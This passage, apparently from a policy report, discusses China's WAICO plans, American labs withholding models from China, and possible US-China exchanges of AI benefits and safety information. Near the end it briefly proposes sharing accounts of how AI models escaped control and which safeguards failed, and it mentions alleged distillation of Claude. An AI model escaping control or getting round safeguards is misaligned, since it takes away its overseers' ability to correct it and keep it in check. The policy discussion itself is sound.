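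IT之家's *总部设上海，世界人工智能合作组织未来将鼓励共建开源生态* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of a state television report, gives the most detail on WAICO's plans. WAICO will prioritize training, joint research and technical cooperation for developing countries. It will also match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, encourage open-source development, and support the United Nations' work on AI. Members may work with anyone else, and joining puts no unnecessary limits on their own AI.

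The agreement sets out WAICO's purposes, structure, decision-making and membership rules, but the summary mentions no budget, compute or guaranteed access to any model. Xi made the specific promises. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that China will offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, open cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and help 30 countries use a Chinese system that warns of dangerous weather.

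The training offer is small. If all the places went to WAICO's other 28 founders, each would get about 36 a year. Huawei alone has promised to train far more people. The weather system may do more good, since it could save lives without giving anyone a better weapon. So far, though, WAICO has given its members much less than Chinese companies have given everyone by publishing their models' weights.

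### Whether the two rivals could share with each other

American laboratories mostly refuse to serve China. In January 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all left it off the lists of countries where people could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Sanctions help explain why some other countries, such as Iran and North Korea, were also missing, but no American law then required a general ban on Chinese users. The bans do not stop all access. Moonshot allegedly distilled Claude, and CEPA mentions reports that China gained access to Mythos.

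China already shares more with the United States than it gets back, because American companies can download Kimi, Qwen and GLM. It didn't negotiate for anything in return, so it can't easily use past releases to bargain. It could offer to delay publishing models that are good at hacking. Washington should value such a delay highly after the tests of K3.1 Pro.

In return, Beijing would probably ask for chips, or at least an end to new controls on them. Access to American models would appeal to it much less, because after June 2026 no Chinese planner would build an important system on a service that Washington can switch off within hours. Washington would want verified limits on training and an end to distillation. Any chips it gave in exchange would help China catch up if the agreement failed.

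Dennis and colleagues see one situation in which the United States might share with a rival anyway. If it gained an extremely dominant position, it could offer China limited benefits as reassurance that it didn't mean to destroy China's economy or security. But with such a lead, the United States would have little need to keep its promise, and China would know that. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, is more sceptical still and thinks China's interest in AI safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American advantage.

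Safety information is the easiest thing for the two countries to share. The United States already gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit, because a collision would endanger everyone's satellites. Similarly, when a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in widely used software such as Linux, Chinese computers that install the update become safer too.

Even this kind of sharing has limits. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos against foreign adversaries, and an agency that attacks computers has reason to keep secret some of the software flaws it could exploit. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) warns that wider sharing among national testing institutes, even friendly ones, makes leaks more likely and could help people misuse AI. The US and China could more safely exchange accounts of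 how models escaped control and which safeguards failed, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

Sharing with other countries is easier than sharing between the US and China, because each rival expects to gain friends and customers. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) points out that the rivalry strongly influences who receives AI's benefits. America's Pax Silica had 24 signatories by the end of June, but its first grants, of up to $50 million each, are for speeding up shipments of chips and minerals. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and China's WAICO, so countries don't have to choose a side yet and can ask each for a better offer.

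This competition helps poorer countries but weakens any bargain that trades access for safety. If the United States demands inspections and China demands nothing, a government that dislikes inspections will go to China. To prevent this, the two would have to set the same conditions. The United States and the Soviet Union did so for nuclear exports after India's 1974 nuclear test. They and other suppliers agreed on what a buyer must promise before receiving sensitive equipment, though neither shared its own weapons technology with the other. A similar agreement could cover compute and access to closed models, but it would do little about models whose weights anyone can download.
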